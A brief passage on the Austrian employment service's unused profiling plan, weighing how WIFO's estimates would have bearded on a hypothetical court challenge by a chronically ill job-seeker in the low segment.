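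The AMS never put its plan into practice, so no court has heard a case from someone refused programmes for being in the low segment. Suppose a 45-year-old man with a chronic illness had brought one. If he had wanted a course from an outside provider, the AMS could have cited WIFO's finding that such training did more for the medium segment. The estimates would have favoured him, though, if he had wanted a created job.
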